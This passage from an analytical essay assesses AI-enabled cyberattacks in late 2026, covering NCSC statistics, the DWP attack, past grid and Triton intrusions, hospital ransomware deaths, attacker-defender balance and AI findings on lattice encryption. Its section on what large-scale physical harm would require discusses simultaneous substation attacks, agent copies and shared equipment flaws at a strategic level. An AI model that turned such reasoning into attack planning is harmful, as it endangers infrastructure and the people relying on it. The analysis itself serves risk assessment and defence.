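The NCSC's yearly figures show no sign of a surge before September. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks. Of these, 337 needed its help, down from 429 in its previous annual review, and 80 were nationally significant, down from 204. The agency may not have classified incidents in quite the same way both years, and it sees only what victims report. Still, models became far better at hacking during that year while serious incidents apparently became rarer. The later rise coincided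 with the spread of free tools, which suggests that attackers had lacked convenient software more than capable models.

The most prominent recent case is the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. On the evening of November 26, the department began taking online services down as a precaution, and some stayed offline for more than 48 hours. Payments continued, and the department added 600 staff to its phone lines. By the following week it had found no evidence of lost customer data, though investigators were still looking.

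Four days after the attack, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. He cited the speed and nature of the activity, which is only indirect evidence because conventional automated tools are also fast. The government has not named the attackers or the AI tools, and International Business Times UK cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

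### Deaths from hacking so far

No cyber-attack is known to have killed anywhere near the thousands of people in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The best-known attacks on physical systems killed nobody.

In December 2015, hackers who had been inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies for months took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The companies restored it by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. A year later, more specialised malware cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices, so that restoring power would damage equipment, but had made mistakes in that part of the code.

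The attack that came closest to killing people was probably Triton, in 2017. The hackers reached the safety controllers that shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. An error in the malware triggered a shutdown, which led engineers to the intrusion. Even if the malware had disabled the controllers, the attackers would still have had to push the plant into a dangerous state to cause an explosion.

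Ransomware in hospitals has probably killed more people than attacks on industrial equipment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched a list of American hospital attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. It looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because hospitals under attack send some new patients elsewhere, which changes how ill their remaining patients are. About 3 in 100 Medicare in-patients normally die in hospital, and during an attack about 4 in 100 did. The study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

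This is a statistical estimate, so nobody can name most of the victims. It leaves out younger patients and anyone harmed by a longer ambulance journey, so the full toll could be higher. However, a study of the 2017 WannaCry attack on England's National Health Service found no significant rise in deaths at the infected hospitals. At least one individual death has been linked to an attack. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, an NHS trust found that the wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

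At the American estimate of one extra death per hundred in-patients, a mass-casualty attack that killed 1,000 people would have to disrupt hospitals with about 100,000 in-patients within the same few weeks. Ransomware gangs have never managed that by attacking hospitals one at a time. Attacking a supplier that many hospitals share might make it easier. In February 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, disrupted hospitals across the United States, though it mostly interrupted their payments rather than their machines.

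### What large-scale physical harm would require

Once attackers have network access, a physical attack still requires them to know what each valve or breaker does, how the process behaves when they change it, and which protections will activate. Much of this differs from plant to plant. AI may well reduce the need for engineers, because an agent can read manuals and diagrams quickly. An early sign is that Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulation of an industrial system in spring 2026. But attackers can rarely rehearse on a copy of a real plant, and in both Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, mistakes in the attackers' code spoiled part of the attack.

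AI helps attackers less with the other obstacles. A crew that can close a breaker by hand does not need the hacked computer, just as pensioners kept getting paid while the DWP's website was down. Pressure valves and other mechanical protections work without software. People also respond once they notice a failure, so an attacker who wants to cause lasting harm must either break something that is slow to replace or keep defeating the repairs.

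The number of deaths from a power cut probably depends most on how long it lasts. Hospitals have generators and water companies have reserves, but fuel runs out. Deaths from storms give some idea of the scale, though they overstate it because storms also kill in other ways. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power, many of them for days in freezing weather. A study commissioned by Puerto Rico's government estimated about 3,000 excess deaths in the months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, which left parts of the island without electricity for most of a year. The outages that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 lasted between one and six hours.

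An attack that physically destroyed large transformers would be much worse than one that switched them off, since replacements can take a year or more to arrive. But it would have to hit many sites at once, because operators generally run a grid to survive the loss of any single large component. Agents could make the biggest difference here, because a state might have only enough specialists to attack a few substations on the same night but could run hundreds of copies of an agent.

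An attack that requires simultaneous break-ins is less likely to succeed with each one added, just as an attack with a long chain of steps is. Even if each break-in had a 95% chance of success, 20 independent ones would all succeed only about one time in three. A flaw in equipment that all the sites share would remove the need for separate break-ins.

The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026 are a mild example of such a shared weakness. In October, hackers tampered with the controls at French supermarkets and raised the temperature in some units above 50°C, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. Retailers had to throw food away, and a second wave of suspected attacks hit several countries in November. The NCSC cited the attacks as a warning about connected equipment, not about AI. The attacks had physical effects at many sites, but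 spoiled food is easy to notice and replace.

Attackers' motives also limit the danger. Ransomware gangs want to be paid, and a state that blacked out a rival's cities in winter would risk war. Either restraint could fail, especially during a war. But hacking seems much less likely than a contagious pathogen to kill thousands of people, because an outage does not spread from person to person and engineers can end it. The stronger reason to treat hacking as a severe danger is financial, because it is easier to imagine an attack reaching OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

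### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. This was the idea behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted early release of Mythos Preview, in which companies reported large numbers of flaws. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, made the same argument in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He added that the British government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover.

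Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They have the source code, and XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed fewer flaws when it had the code too. Once defenders fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three defensive uses of AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response.

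But once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, and publishing the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In May 2025, the NCSC warned that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would shrink it further. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, now tells organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. A hospital that must check each update against its medical equipment will struggle to do that.

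The Record reports that the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers flaws faster than most organisations can fix them. For example, a hypothetical company that can install 100 patches a month can keep up if it needs 90. If AI raises that need to 300, its backlog grows by 200 a month, even though the software it uses is getting safer. Early access helps defenders find flaws and write patches much more than it helps them install patches.

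Legacy systems are even harder to protect. Many in the energy sector were built before anyone planned to connect them to the internet, and some cannot run modern security controls or accept patches, so their owners can only isolate, monitor or replace them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames years of "tech on the cheap", meaning that organisations kept obsolete equipment running to save money.

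The attacks since September also involve weaknesses that Project Glasswing does little about. For example, a software company can't patch a password that its customer never changed. But the attackers' tools were first made to help organisations find these weaknesses in their own systems, and any company can download them. The NCSC also recommends limiting how many requests one account can make and planting fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch, which give early warning and waste an agent's time.

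In The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects "quite a painful correction" followed by a much better situation. He thinks organisations able to use AI for defence will do well and many others will suffer. This seems more convincing than a single answer for everyone on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. A browser maker with its own security researchers may already be getting harder to attack, while a small water company with 20-year-old controllers is probably getting easier. Organisations like the water company matter more for physical harm.

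### The forecasts to 2028

In its annual report of November 3, 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" (roughly 80 to 90% on the scale it uses) that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Some headlines overstated this prediction, which concerns one attack by criminals in which AI plays some part. The NCSC did not predict that the attack would do serious damage or succeed because of AI. The prediction may be hard to check, because investigators cannot always tell quickly whether attackers used AI, as the DWP case shows.

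The agency also expects hostile states to use AI routinely. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Horne named China as the state best placed to use it against British infrastructure, and notes that China, Russia and Iran have all denied such accusations. In a speech earlier in the year, reported in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, Horne said that hackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028. He also traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states, which have more patience and engineering knowledge than ransomware gangs and may want disruption more than money.

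Other warnings have shorter timescales. In June, the intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States said in a rare joint statement that advanced AI would probably increase the risk to businesses and governments within months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The rise in attacks since September fits that forecast. In November, Horne spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The NCSC has a reason to emphasise the danger, because part of its job is to persuade organisations to spend more on security. But it also said that AI had not produced new kinds of attack, which makes its warnings more credible.

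### AI and encryption

Two separate developments in mathematics caused alarm about encryption within three days. On November 30, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new encryption standards rely on hard lattice problems. Governments want organisations to adopt these standards because future quantum computers could break many current methods. Anthropic said the result posed no practical threat but made the company somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run.

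Specialists who reviewed the work were calmer, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that running the method against lattice encryption would need unrealistic amounts of computing power. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned that organisations that stopped upgrading would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

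On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their cryptographic upgrades immediately. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official said the discoveries were different from Anthropic's published work. The official would not name the companies, and the NSA has not explained what they found, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are.

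The same day, the NSA and two other American agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption now in use. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the two statements are about different questions. Spies can collect encrypted messages today and read them years later if someone finds a way to break the encryption. A military secret that must be kept until 2040 is therefore at risk from a method discovered in 2035. The risk is much lower for someone buying a train ticket online.

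Encryption failures would threaten secrets more directly than lives. However, related methods prove that a software update comes from its maker, and an attacker who could forge that proof could send malicious updates to thousands of sites at once. Neither government statement claims that anyone can do this. The new standards would help only where organisations can install them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that "cannot be remediated immediately". Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor expects critical infrastructure operators to be among those that struggle to upgrade fast enough.
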